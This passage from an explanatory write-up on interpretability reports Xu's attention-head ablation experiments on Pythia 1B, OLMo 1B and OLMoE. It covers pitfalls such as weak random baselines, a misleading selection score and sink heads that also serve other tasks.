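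In Xu's greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to choose an ending above 32. The successor task asks for the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. The variable-binding task states where two people live and then asks about one of them. For each task, Xu selected the five heads whose attention best fitted the task. In the greater-than task, for example, a fitting head attends from the last token to "32". The table shows how removing the selected heads changed accuracy, in percentage points. The figures in parentheses show the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

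| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Successor | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| Variable binding | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

The clearest success is the greater-than task in Pythia, where the five selected heads account for most of the model's ability and random heads account for none of it. The largest drop in the table, for OLMo on the successor task, is much weaker evidence because all five selected heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. Removing Xu's first random draw of heads lowered performance by 41 points, which made the selected heads look twice as important as random ones, but the average drop over ten draws was 58 points.

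The successor score also selected a head for the wrong reason. It was meant to find heads that attend to the current token, but the top head in Pythia gave that token only 7% of its attention and the previous token 91%. The score is the ratio of attention on the target to attention on other positions, and it was high because only about 2% of this head's attention went to positions besides these two.

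In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads hurt performance more than removing the task's own heads on all three of these tasks, with drops of 6, 58 and 38 points. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, and Xu proposes that such models rely especially on previous-token heads. The evidence so far comes from one model, and on the greater-than task the two drops differed by less than 2 points.

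The results also don't show that data or architecture caused the differences between the models, because each model was trained only once. Xu had earlier trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on text that included a code-word repetition task, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models used different heads. In one, removing four heads from the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. In another, removing all 32 heads in those layers lowered it only from 84% to 83%.

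### Heads with several jobs

These errors occur partly because a head's label from one test may not describe what it does on another. Xu's screen labels head 12.8 in OLMo 1B an attention sink, but it is also one of the model's three induction heads. It ranks second for attention to the right name in IOI sentences and first on the greater-than task, and removing it lowers accuracy on variable binding by 10 points.

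In Pythia 1B, removing the five heads that best fitted the variable-binding task raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five are labelled as sinks, and Xu suggests that their output as sinks interferes with the rest of the computation. They may also have been copying the wrong city, since they gave it nearly as much attention as the right one. One of them, head 8.5, also ranks first on the greater-than task, where its group is essential.

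When Xu excluded sinks in Pythia and removed the next-best heads instead, accuracy fell to 32.8%, so the exclusion uncovered heads that help. In OLMo 1B, the same step discarded the heads that mattered. All five of its best-fitting heads are labelled as sinks, and removing three of them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points. Removing five heads chosen after the exclusion lowered it by less than one point. Most of OLMo's heads are labelled as sinks, so excluding them leaves few candidates.

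Xu recommends removing each selected head individually to see which help and which hinder. This would have caught the problem in Pythia, where each of the five heads individually hindered the model. It would not reliably find heads that can replace one another, like many of the heads Wang removed from GPT-2 small.
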